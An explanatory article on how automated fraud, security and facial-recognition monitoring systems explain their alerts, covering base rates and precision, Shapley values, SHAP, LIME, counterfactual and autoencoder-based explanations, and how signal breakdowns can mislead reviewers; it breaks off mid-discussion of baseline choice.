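# Explaining AI alerts in security, fraud and compliance monitoring: faithful and misleading explanations

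## What does an AI alert tell its reader, and when is its explanation faithful?

An AI alert is a case that an automated monitoring system selects from a stream of events for a person to review. Banks use these systems to find stolen cards and laundered money, companies use them to find intruders on their networks, and police forces use them to find wanted people in crowds. Many systems attach an explanation to each alert, such as a list of signals with weights, a percentage, a link to a record, or a paragraph of prose. The explanation sometimes gives the real reason the system raised the alert, and the reviewer deciding what to do will naturally assume that it does. An explanation is *faithful* when it accurately represents how the model behaved on the case. A clear explanation can be unfaithful even if every detail it gives about the customer or event is true.

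### From data to decision

In payment fraud detection, software turns each transaction into features, which are numbers or categories such as the amount, the distance from the last purchase, or the time since the customer first paid this recipient. A model trained on past cases combines the features into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system raises an alert, which a fraud analyst investigates and then closes or escalates. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal for automating card-fraud investigations with a language model, the results of investigations usually return to the detection system as new rules or retraining data. An analyst who wrongly clears a fraud may therefore also mislabel a training example.

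The model often combines many decision trees. According to *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026), the industry favours such models because they perform well and score payments quickly at large scale, though their predictions can be hard to interpret.

The institution chooses the threshold, and staffing can influence that choice as much as risk does. *PixSim* (2026), an open-source simulator of instant-payment fraud, compares several policies. One raises alerts above a cutoff but caps their number per hour. Another adds a second, higher cutoff above which the bank blocks the payment without review. A third raises the alert cutoff as the analysts' queue grows, so the same payment with the same score can produce an alert at a quiet hour and pass at a busy one, a difference that an explanation of the score does not cover.

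Money-laundering monitoring works similarly, but the possible outcomes differ. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the analyst must decide quickly whether the activity has a benign explanation, needs deeper investigation, or should go into a report of suspicious activity.

In a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks, more steps separate the event from the reader. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes detection tools that generate alerts from raw activity records, and further software that filters, ranks and groups those alerts. First-tier analysts then sort the alerts and pass those that look serious to colleagues who investigate incidents. An explanation from one program may not cover what the other programs did.

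Live facial recognition compares passing faces with a watchlist, and its score measures how similar two faces are. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a six-hour deployment in Ilford, in east London, on 6 January. The cameras scanned roughly 18,285 faces against a watchlist of 16,843 people, with the threshold set at 0.64. All 12 alerts were confirmed as true. Seven led to an arrest, two to another outcome and three to no action, so officers still had to decide what to do after a correct match.

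### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a system monitors 100,000 events, of which 100 are bad. Its detector catches 90% of the bad events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 90 true alerts and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900). A reviewer who opens one of these alerts at random has about a one in twelve chance of finding a bad event (90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%). This share of alerts that are true is called precision.

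The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of all events that are bad), *d* for the share of bad events that the detector catches, and *f* for the share of harmless events that it flags:

precision = *b·d* / (*b·d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

With *b* at 0.001, the false-alarm rate *f* has 999 times the weight of the detection rate *d*. Perfect detection would raise precision in the example only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate, to 0.1%, would raise it to about 47%.

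Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small site that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector missed nothing and gave one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, only about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. At one false alarm per thousand harmless records, only around 2% would be correct, and he thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off. The fallacy in the title is assuming that a 1% false alarm rate makes an alarm 99% likely to be correct.

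A higher threshold brings fewer false alerts and more missed attacks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that its detector of malicious commands produced far more false positives than its developers had expected, which they attributed to base rates. The paper still recommends tolerating false positives, and having analysts sift them, rather than risking missing real attacks. That is reasonable if the analysts keep reading the alerts carefully, which Axelsson doubted they would.

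Real figures can be more lopsided than the invented ones. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. About 0.01% were connected with a successful attack. The rest were not all mistakes. At least 27% concerned attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers", in which the system correctly matched a security event that had a legitimate explanation. Practitioners in *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. Precision therefore depends on which alerts an organisation counts as true. The Illinois centre runs an unusually open network, and Yang and colleagues do not expect their numbers to hold everywhere.

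Precision can improve even as the number of alerts grows. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a month of live use of a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts pass on criminal proceeds. Monthly alerts rose from 211 under the old rules to 302, and a larger share of them were worthwhile.

The error rate for camera surveillance depends heavily on whether errors are counted as a share of faces scanned or of alerts. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece, cites a police trial in Western Australia that scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police published an error rate of 0.0009% of faces, but the rate that matters to an officer responding to an alert is the share of alerts that are wrong, which was nearly 4%. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras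 at London stations* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the technology, reports over 330,000 faces scanned and one alert, which was false. The false-alarm rate per face was even lower than in Australia, but precision was zero, though that figure rests on a single alert.

### Four kinds of explanation

Imagine that at 02:14 a customer's account sends £4,800 to a recipient added seven minutes earlier, from a phone the bank has not seen before. The model gives the payment a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. The alert could include any of these lines.

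| Kind of explanation | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Signal breakdown | New recipient +0.38; new device +0.27; amount against usual spending +0.19; age of account −0.06 |
| Confidence score | Likelihood of fraud: 91% |
| Evidence reference | See login record, 02:05; compare case 4471 (confirmed fraud, March) |
| Written account | An unfamiliar phone logged in, added a recipient and sent £4,800 within minutes, which suggests that a third party has taken over the account. |

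A signal breakdown is a claim about how much each feature raised or lowered the model's score. Usually a separate method computes it after the model has produced the score, which makes it a post-hoc explanation. The confidence score is a claim about how likely the alert is to be right, and it gives no reasons. A score of "91%" can be read as a probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 91 of every 100 payments with that score are fraudulent.

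An evidence reference lets the reviewer open the record and confirm that the login took place, but it doesn't show whether the login affected the score. References to old cases fit how fraud teams already work, since analysts often compare a suspect payment with past ones to understand why the scores differ. The written account, now usually written by a language model, reads most like a colleague's note. Only this line includes a story about a third party, and the fraud model may have no feature that corresponds to that story.

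Actual systems mix these. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) proposes three items for each alert: the three largest feature contributions to the score, the account's deviation from its own behaviour over the previous 30 days, and a note of whether two separate anomaly detectors also found the case unusual. Only the contributions are about why the main model gave its score. The deviation describes the customer, and the note describes the results of other models. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), the breakdown of the score and a set of reference cases go first to a language-model agent rather than a person. The agent investigates payments with intermediate scores, and a fixed policy then resolves each case automatically or sends it to a person.

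### Faithful, plausible, correct, useful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Most later work relies on this distinction. An explanation can have either property without the other, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also doesn't depend on whether the model was correct. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, similarly separates explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, because a system can be right while its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Whether an explanation is useful, meaning that it helps its reader do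 the job, is a further question.

Faithful explanations of false alerts are common in security operations centres. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed analysts real alarms, including a batch of 15 about port scanning, the systematic probing of machines for open connections. The organisation's own vulnerability scanner had triggered these 15 during a scheduled scan. The explanation "one internal machine probed many others" would be faithful to the detector and true of the network, even though there was no attack. It would also be useful, because it would lead the analyst to look up what the machine was for.

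The opposite case, an unfaithful explanation of a correct alert, is easier to miss. Suppose the £4,800 payment is fraud, but the model scored it highly because the receiving account resembles accounts in earlier frauds, and the new phone made almost no difference. The written explanation in the table is then unfaithful, even though the phone was new and the alert is right. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. A reviewer who reads about the phone may ring the customer, hear that she bought a new one last week, and close the alert without looking at the receiving account.

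An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust outputs with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model relied on. Better decisions by reviewers are therefore no evidence that an explanation is faithful. In the money-mule deployment, analysts said that the written narratives reduced the effort of sorting alerts. This feedback is evidence only of usefulness.

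An explanation can also match the model's behaviour closely and still look odd. Turner (2016), in *A Model Explanation System*, explained why a face classifier had correctly recognised Colin Powell. The explanation picked out dark shading on the left of his chin and below his left eye; in many of the training photographs the light came from his right. It scored 0.865 on Turner's measure of how well an explanation separates the cases the classifier accepts from those it rejects, on which the classifier's own rule would score 1. People don't identify a face by its lighting, but the explanation is very useful to a developer because it suggests that the classifier may fail on a photograph lit from the other side.

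Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. The judge can't check this by inspecting the explanation because, as they point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful on every input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which cases.

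### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Reviewers need to know where to look next. Turner observes that card fraud analysts often insist on knowing why an alert was raised, because an opaque alert makes it hard to proceed. Reviewers also have to justify their decisions, sometimes to a customer after a wrong one, which is harder than making them. Moosmann and colleagues asked 12 full-time analysts at one European centre to judge six sets of real alarms and give their reasons. The decision was right in 83% of the answers, but only 39% of the explanations identified the actual cause. In this small sample, analysts sometimes reached the right decision without being able to explain it correctly, and their confidence did not indicate which explanations were accurate.

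Model developers use explanations to find faults, so they need faithful ones even when the result looks odd. When Turner applied his method to a credit-scoring model, he found that in about 1% of test cases the explanation was a loan term of less than 22 months. It was unclear to him why the model should treat shorter loans as riskier, and a more plausible but less faithful explanation would have hidden this behavior.

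An auditor wants to know whether the system worked as its owner claims across all the alerts. This requires a record of each score, along with the model version and threshold in use at the time. The threshold may change within an hour under a policy like the queue-dependent one in *PixSim*. The auditor also needs evidence that the explanations were faithful across many cases.

People flagged by an alert need something they can contest. This practical need is separate from what the law entitles them to, and the case of Jalil Richardson, reported in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026), shows why it matters. Jacksonville investigators used facial recognition software on footage of a man selling a stolen car, and it returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86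 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume the match was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo lineup. In a lawsuit over a similar arrest, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that such a lineup is hardly independent, since the software is designed to return people who look like the culprit, even when the match is false.

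Richardson needed to know that a software match had started the case, which image it came from, and that 85% referred to the likeness between two pictures, not the probability that he was the seller. A list of weighted facial features would have helped him little. He also needed to know what other evidence the police had. Eurasia Review bases a test for any such case on this last point: without the algorithm's suggestion, what reliable, independently obtained evidence still connects the person to the offence?

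## How is an alert's score broken down into signals?

A signal breakdown divides a model's score among the signals that went into it. This is trivial if the model just adds a fixed number of points for each signal, such as a new recipient or a large amount. In most fraud models, though, the effect of one signal depends on the others.

Take a payment model with only two signals: a new payee (a recipient the customer has never paid before) and an unusually large amount. It gives these scores:

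| | Usual amount | Unusually large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Known payee | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| New payee | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.80, only a large payment to a new payee raises an alert. A large payment or a new payee alone barely moves the score, but together they raise it by 0.85, which the breakdown has to divide between the two signals.

### Shapley values

The usual method comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. For an alert, a signal's contribution is the average amount the score changes when that signal is added, taken over every possible order of adding the signals one at a time.

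Adding the new payee first raises the score from 0.05 to 0.10, a rise of 0.05. Adding it after the large amount raises the score from 0.15 to 0.90, a rise of 0.75. The new payee's share is the average of these two rises, 0.40. The large amount adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.80 when it comes second, so its share is 0.45. The two shares add up to 0.85, the total rise from 0.05 to 0.90.

For any number of signals, the share of signal *i* is

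φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

*M* is the number of signals, *S* is a group of signals that doesn't include *i*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the signals in *S* are present. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the signals in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the rise in the score when *i* joins them. With two signals, *S* is either empty or contains the other signal, and each case has a weight of one half.

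Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that this is the only additive breakdown with three properties. First, the shares plus the starting value equal the model's score. Second, a missing feature gets a share of zero. Third, if a change to the model increases a feature's effect on the score or leaves it the same, regardless of the other features, that feature's share does not fall.

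The Shapley split also seems to match intuition. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) showed 34 people a small model in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what the Shapley method gives.

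However, most of the rise in the score comes from the combination of the two signals, while the values 0.40 and 0.45 make them look separate and moderately strong. Lundberg and colleagues therefore also define interaction values. In the payment example, the joint effect is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.70, which leaves 0.05 for the new payee alone and 0.10 for the large amount alone. Interaction values describe the model better, but they make the explanation longer because 100 features form 4,950 pairs.

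### SHAP and the choice of baseline

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so none can be left out when calculating a score. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee, instead uses the expected score when only some features are known. It starts from the average score over a set of cases and estimates how the expected score moves towards the actual score as the case's features become known, averaged over all the orders in which they could be revealed. Each feature's share describes the model's output and doesn't measure how strongly that feature is connected with actual fraud.

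Each signal's share of the score depends on the baseline, the starting point for the breakdown. Suppose a bank compares the alert with 100 past payments: 80 of the usual size to known payees, 10 of the usual size to new payees, 2 large ones to known payees and 8 large ones to new payees. Their average score is 0.125. The same alert from the same model then has at least five correct breakdowns.

| The alert compared with | Starting score | New payee | Large amount |
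|---|---|---|---|
| A usual payment to a known payee | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| A usual payment to a new payee | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| A large payment to a known payee | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The average payment, gaps filled from all 100 | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| The average payment, gaps filled from matching payments | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.535 |

The last two rows differ in how they fill in an unknown feature. Suppose a payment is known to be large but its payee is unknown. One row uses the share of new payees among all 100 payments, which is 18%, so the expected score is 0.82 × 0.15 + 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.285. The other uses the share among the ten large payments, which is 80%, so the expected score is 0.75. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call these the interventional and the conditional value, and note that they agree only when the features are independent. They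 conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports a breakdown should report its assumptions too.

The first row is useful to an analyst comparing this payment with the customer's routine payments, and the second, which credits only the amount, to one asking why it stood out among payments to new payees. A line such as "new payee +0.40" is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison produced it.

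### Why TreeSHAP is fast

The formula sums over every group of signals, and the number of groups doubles with each added signal, so a model with 100 signals has about 10³⁰ groups. Lundberg and Lee proposed Kernel SHAP, an approximation that works for any model. It scores a sample of the groups and estimates all the shares at once by regression. Fraud teams mostly use ensembles of decision trees, for which Lundberg and colleagues developed a much faster algorithm, TreeSHAP.

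A tree handles an unknown feature easily. Suppose it splits first on the amount and then on the payee. If only the amount is known, the algorithm follows the "large" branch, then averages the scores from both payee branches, weighted by how many training payments went each way. With the 100 payments above as training data, the average is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.75.

TreeSHAP is faster because it does this for all the groups together. It goes down each tree once and, at every split, tracks what proportion of the groups of each size would reach that point. In a model with 100 features, a leaf ten splits deep depends on at most ten of them, so the other ninety drop out of its calculation. For *T* trees with *L* leaves each and *M* features, the work falls from the order of *T·L*·2^*M* to *T·L·D*², where *D* is the depth of the deepest tree. The breakdowns for separate trees add up to the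 breakdown for the ensemble. In the 2018 paper, a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain, which is quick enough to attach a breakdown to every alert.

The model adds up the outputs of its trees, so the natural unit for each signal's contribution is the unit of that sum. In many fraud models this is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of fraud, which the software converts to a score between 0 and 1 only at the end. In log-odds, the new payee contributes 2.34 and the large amount 2.80. A reviewer who took "+2.34" for a probability would be confused, because a probability can't exceed 1.

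The Saabas method, a fast shortcut that predates TreeSHAP, follows the case down the tree and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average score. If the tree splits on the amount first, the average rises from 0.125 to 0.75 to 0.90, so the amount gets 0.625 and the payee 0.15. If the tree splits on the payee first, the payee gets 0.33 and the amount 0.44. The shares add up correctly either way, but they reflect only one order of the features. Lundberg and colleagues showed that with this method a feature's share can fall when the model is changed to rely on it more.

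When explanations take little compute, a team can also use them to monitor the whole system. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) broke down a hospital model's errors, instead of its predictions, after the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The fault was not visible in the overall error rate, but the share of error attributed to one of the rooms changed visibly when the labels were swapped.

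### LIME's straight-line fit

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a simple formula. LIME needs only to send cases to the model and read the scores, so it works on any model.

The method first makes variants of the case by switching signals off. The payment alert has four, including the original; with more signals, LIME draws a random sample. The model scores each variant: 0.90 for the original, 0.10 without the large amount, 0.15 without the new payee, and 0.05 with neither. LIME then weights the variants by how close they are to the original. Say that each switched-off signal halves the weight, so that the weights are 1, ½, ½ and ¼. Finally, it finds the linear formula with the smallest weighted squared error:

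score ≈ −0.261 + 0.517 (if the payee is new) + 0.567 (if the amount is large)

The coefficients are the explanation. They rank the signals in the same order as the Shapley values but are larger, and the formula gives the alert a score of about 0.82 instead of 0.90. When neither signal is present, it gives −0.26, which isn't a possible score. No linear formula can fit a model in which the two signals matter mainly in combination. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, even for inputs close to the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the result to the user.

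The coefficients also depend on how "close" is defined. If all four variants count equally, the coefficients become 0.40 and 0.45. If the distant variants get almost no weight, they approach 0.75 and 0.80, which are the drops in the score when each signal alone is removed from the full alert. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weighting that makes the fit return the Shapley values for any number of signals. Kernel SHAP uses this weighting, which forces the formula to match the model exactly on the original case and on the case with everything switched off.

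LIME also lets the user set a maximum number of features for an explanation, and it selects that many before fitting the final coefficients.

### "The alert would not have fired if"

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the case that would have led to a different result, without giving weights to the signals. The change should be as small as possible, with everything else about the case staying the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that she was refused on an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted on £45,000.

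For the payment alert, the search starts from the score of 0.90 and changes one signal at a time. The score falls to 0.15 with a known payee and to 0.10 with a usual amount. Both are below the threshold, so there is no need to try changing both signals together. This gives two explanations. The alert would not have fired if the customer had paid this recipient before, or if the amount had been normal for her. If the model counts anything over £2,000 as unusually large for this customer, and she sent £4,800, the second explanation can be more exact: the alert would not have fired if she had sent £2,000 or less.

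Shapley shares don't show what the score would be if a signal changed. Subtracting the new payee's 0.40 from 0.90 leaves 0.50, but the model's score for the same payment to a known payee is 0.15. A reviewer needs this counterfactual score to tell whether the alert would still be raised after a correction, for example if the "new" payee turns out to be an old one with a new account number.

It is less clear which change is the smallest, because there is no common unit for comparing a different payee with a payment £2,800 lower. Wachter and colleagues say the measure of distance should depend on the circumstances, and think several varied counterfactuals are often more helpful than the single closest one. They meant counterfactuals for the people a decision affects, who could use them to contest it or do better next time. In fraud detection, a thief could learn from the same explanation to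 stay under £2,000. Wachter and colleagues list the risk of such gaming among the reasons companies give for keeping their algorithms private.

### When the detector has no labels

The models discussed so far learn from past cases labeled as fraud or not. Many network detectors have no such labels and learn only what normal traffic looks like. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Training on normal records makes it good at rebuilding them. The score is the reconstruction error, the gap between the record and its rebuilt version, and a large error raises an alert.

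An autoencoder's score is the sum of the squared errors for each feature, so each feature's share can be read directly. Suppose an autoencoder for payments, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1, receives an amount of 0.9 and reconstructs it as 0.3. It reconstructs the newness of the payee as 0.6 instead of 1, and the hour of day as 0.2 instead of 0.1. The squared errors are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01, so the amount accounts for 68% of the total, the payee for 30% and the hour for 2%. *Peek Inside the Closed World* (2019), a paper on detecting floods of malicious traffic aimed at cloud services, calculates contributions this way.

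Unlike the earlier shares, these percentages show which parts of the record fit the normal pattern worst. They don't measure fraud itself or explain why the fit was poor. For example, the network may have rebuilt the amount as a low value because the payee was new and first payments in the training data were small. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) adds a step that picks out the features with the largest errors, then uses SHAP to find which inputs influenced each rebuilt value.

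An autoencoder may rebuild some features badly even in normal traffic, so the largest error is not always the most abnormal one. *Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2023) instead ranks features by p-value, the share of normal records with an error at least as large on the same feature. If 40% of normal records have an error of at least 0.30 on one feature, and one in a thousand has an error of at least 0.08 on another, then an error of 0.08 on the second feature ranks above an error of 0.30 on the first.

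They tested this by adding noise to one known feature of a network record and checking where each method ranked it. According to slides that Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2024) presented under the same title, the altered feature had an average rank of 1.39 by p-value, 1.49 by plain error, 2.15 by SHAP and 7.8 in a random order. SHAP took 28 seconds per record, and the p-values took 1.9 milliseconds. The p-values' lead over plain error is small, and artificial noise in one feature is easier to locate than a real attack, which may disturb many features at once. Still, the test gives little reason to spend the extra time on SHAP for this kind of detector.

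The output is a ranked list of attributes. For one real alert, triggered by an attempt to guess a website password by brute force, the top five were the browser, the operating system, two versions of the server's status code, and the position of the request within its connection (84th). An analyst has to work out the attack from these. But the lists also helped Lanvin and colleagues discover a port scan that the makers of a standard test dataset had failed to label as an attack. They found it by investigating odd connection states that ranked near the top for many supposed false alarms.

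*XION* (2026) ranks features by when each first broke its usual relationship with the others during a day of traffic, rather than by size. This gives the analyst something closer to a sequence of events.

### From numbers to what the reviewer sees

A model with dozens of features produces dozens of numbers per alert. The software typically sorts them by size, keeps the top few and replaces the feature names with readable phrases.

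Shortening the list of signals removes information. In the example alert for the £4,800 payment, the four signals add up to 0.78 and the score is 0.91, which implies a starting score of 0.13. A display limited to the top three would leave out the age of the customer's account, the only signal in her favour. The numbers would also no longer add up to the score, unless the designer included a line for "all other signals".

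A team can word the explanation by writing a fixed phrase for each feature and direction. If "minutes since payee added" is low and pushes the score up, the reviewer sees "Recipient added very recently". The same signal always produces the same words, which makes the phrases easy to check. Turner's system for card-fraud alerts works from conditions instead of weights. If two features passed their limits, for example, the analyst might read that someone had used the card twice in person in the USA that day and then spent $1,700 in another country.

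The translation can also add an interpretation that isn't in the model. *DeepAID* (2021), which explains a network anomaly by comparing it with a similar normal record, includes a table of feature names, their meanings and an expert's interpretation. One feature, the number of packets a machine sent within a tenth of a second, was 300, compared with about 100 in the normal record. The expert interpreted this as "a large number of packets sent from the same host (possibly Scan)", adding the suspicion of a scan to a packet count from the detector's input. In a false alarm from the same table, one feature was around 10²⁸, compared with a normal value of 10, and the expert blamed the software that calculated the features.

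*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) documents an early full design at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, only 129 of them labelled as fraud. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and still had an error rate of 27.7%. The fraud team received only a score for each policy.

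The researchers built two dashboards. One was a table of features ranked by contribution, with a bar for each contribution and a curve showing how the score would change if that feature alone took other values. The contributions came from a method that credits each split along a tree's path, much like Saabas's. The other dashboard showed a handful of if-then rules. The software generated artificial cases close to the policy, used the forests to label them, and trimmed the trees' rules down to conditions that still reproduced the labels. Because trimming loses detail, this dashboard also indicated how faithful the rules were to the model.

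Five fraud experts tried the dashboards, liked them, and preferred the rules. The curves were mostly flat because the model relied on many features together, and no single one changed the score much. The three techniques picked out different features as important for the same policy, but the experts didn't object. They trusted whichever explanation they saw, even when the researchers tried to make them doubt it, and they mistook correlations in the model for causes of fraud. Some rules looked absurd because Achmea's data used values such as 9999 to fill gaps. For example, a rule could require that an illness had lasted less than 50 years, which only meant that somebody had filled in the field.

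*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a dashboard for network intrusion alerts. It shows each feature's value beside the feature's mean, median and mode, with a bar for how strongly the feature supports or opposes each of six possible classes of event. The dashboard sorts raw features into groups such as "packet counts", and a software agent suggests which group to look at next. Splitting the explanation by class helps analysts who have to decide what kind of attack is happening as well as whether there is one.

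A breakdown of an alert's score can show only the signals that the model received. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) used alerts from the security team at TalTech, a university in Estonia, and removed the text of the triggering rule, the time and both machines' addresses before training. An analyst there may well start with those details, and will have to find them in the alert itself.

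## When does a signal breakdown misstate why the model raised the alert?

A breakdown can be calculated correctly and still mislead a reviewer who takes it as the answer to a different question about the score. In other cases, the numbers are unreliable because the software estimated them from a small random sample, or the display shortens and rewords the breakdown until it no longer matches the model.

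### Signals that work together

In the two-signal example, subtracting the new payee's share of 0.40 from the score suggests 0.50 for a known payee, when the model would give 0.15. Nothing in the breakdown warns the reviewer, since a model with no interaction at all can produce the same numbers:

| Payment | Score, model with interaction | Score, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount, known payee | 0.05 | 0.05 |
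| Usual amount, new payee | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Large amount, known payee | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Large amount, new payee | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shares in the alert (payee, amount) | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45 |

For the additive model, the subtraction gives the right score. Interaction values would distinguish the two models but make the explanation much longer. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) discusses a more compact option called Shapley residuals, which measure how far the model departs from the additive model that the shares imply. In the table, payments with only one of the two signals score 0.35 lower than the shares imply. A display could warn in one line that the signals count mainly in combination. A counterfactual score is simpler for showing the effect of one particular correction, such as a different payee.

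### Signals that occur together

Now suppose a model's score starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.80 if the payee is new. The model ignores the customer's device, but in this bank's data a new device and a new payee always appear together, in 10% of payments. The average score is 0.13 and the alert scores 0.85, so the breakdown has to divide a difference of 0.72 among the signals.

The interventional method from the previous section breaks the correlation between device and payee. It fills in an unknown payee from all payments, whatever the device, so learning about the device never changes the expected score. The payee gets 0.72 and the device gets 0. The conditional method keeps the correlation. Once the device is known to be new, the payee must be new too, so the expected score goes straight to 0.85. Whichever signal comes first gets the whole 0.72 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.36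 across the two orders.

An analyst who sees "new device +0.36" might call the customer, learn that she has bought a phone, and consider half the case resolved. But the model would have given the payment the same score, 0.85, if she had used her old phone.

Researchers disagree about which division is right. In Sarpong and Commey's summary, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional value for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional value in risk management because the interventional one tests the model on cases that never occur, such as a new payee on an old device. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. It also notes that some researchers welcome credit for a feature the model does not use. For example, a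 lender may have removed a sensitive characteristic from its model while other features still act as proxies for it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional methods depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loan data and reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order each method ranked them. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because in their model a feature's interventional share is exactly the change that resetting it produces. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The conditional method therefore suits a biologist who wants to learn about the genes and cares little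 about the particular model, while the interventional method suits a refused applicant who wants to know about the bank's model.

A reviewer asking why the system raised an alert is closer to the applicant, which favours the interventional value. But interventional values can differ between two models that give the same score to every payment the bank has ever seen. Suppose a second model matches the first on all those payments but adds 0.40 for a new payee and 0.40 for a new device. The interventional method gives each signal 0.36 in the second model, compared with 0.72 and 0 in the first. The whole difference comes from combinations that don't exist in the data. This is harmless when anyone can read the formula. In a large ensemble or neural network, the scores for such combinations may be accidental, because no training case has constrained them. Someone can also make an explanation misleading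 on purpose. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that a biased model can come with harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

Grouping the correlated signals avoids much of the problem. In the example, both methods give the payee and device a combined share of 0.72. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats a borrower's balance, credit limit and utilisation as one block. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three would create a record that no applicant could have. But a share for the whole block doesn't show which of its fields the reviewer should check.

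### A different comparison, a different leading signal

The previous section gave five correct breakdowns of one alert, each against a different baseline. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) examined how the choice of baseline affects explanations of real card payments. They note that software for explaining image models often uses an all-black picture as its baseline, but fraud detection has no universal equivalent. They explained one fraudulent transaction twice, first against only normal payments and then against only fraudulent ones. The leading signals stayed fairly consistent for simple models such as logistic regression, but changed more for random forests, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, which include the types that fraud teams favour. One transaction is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism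 is general.

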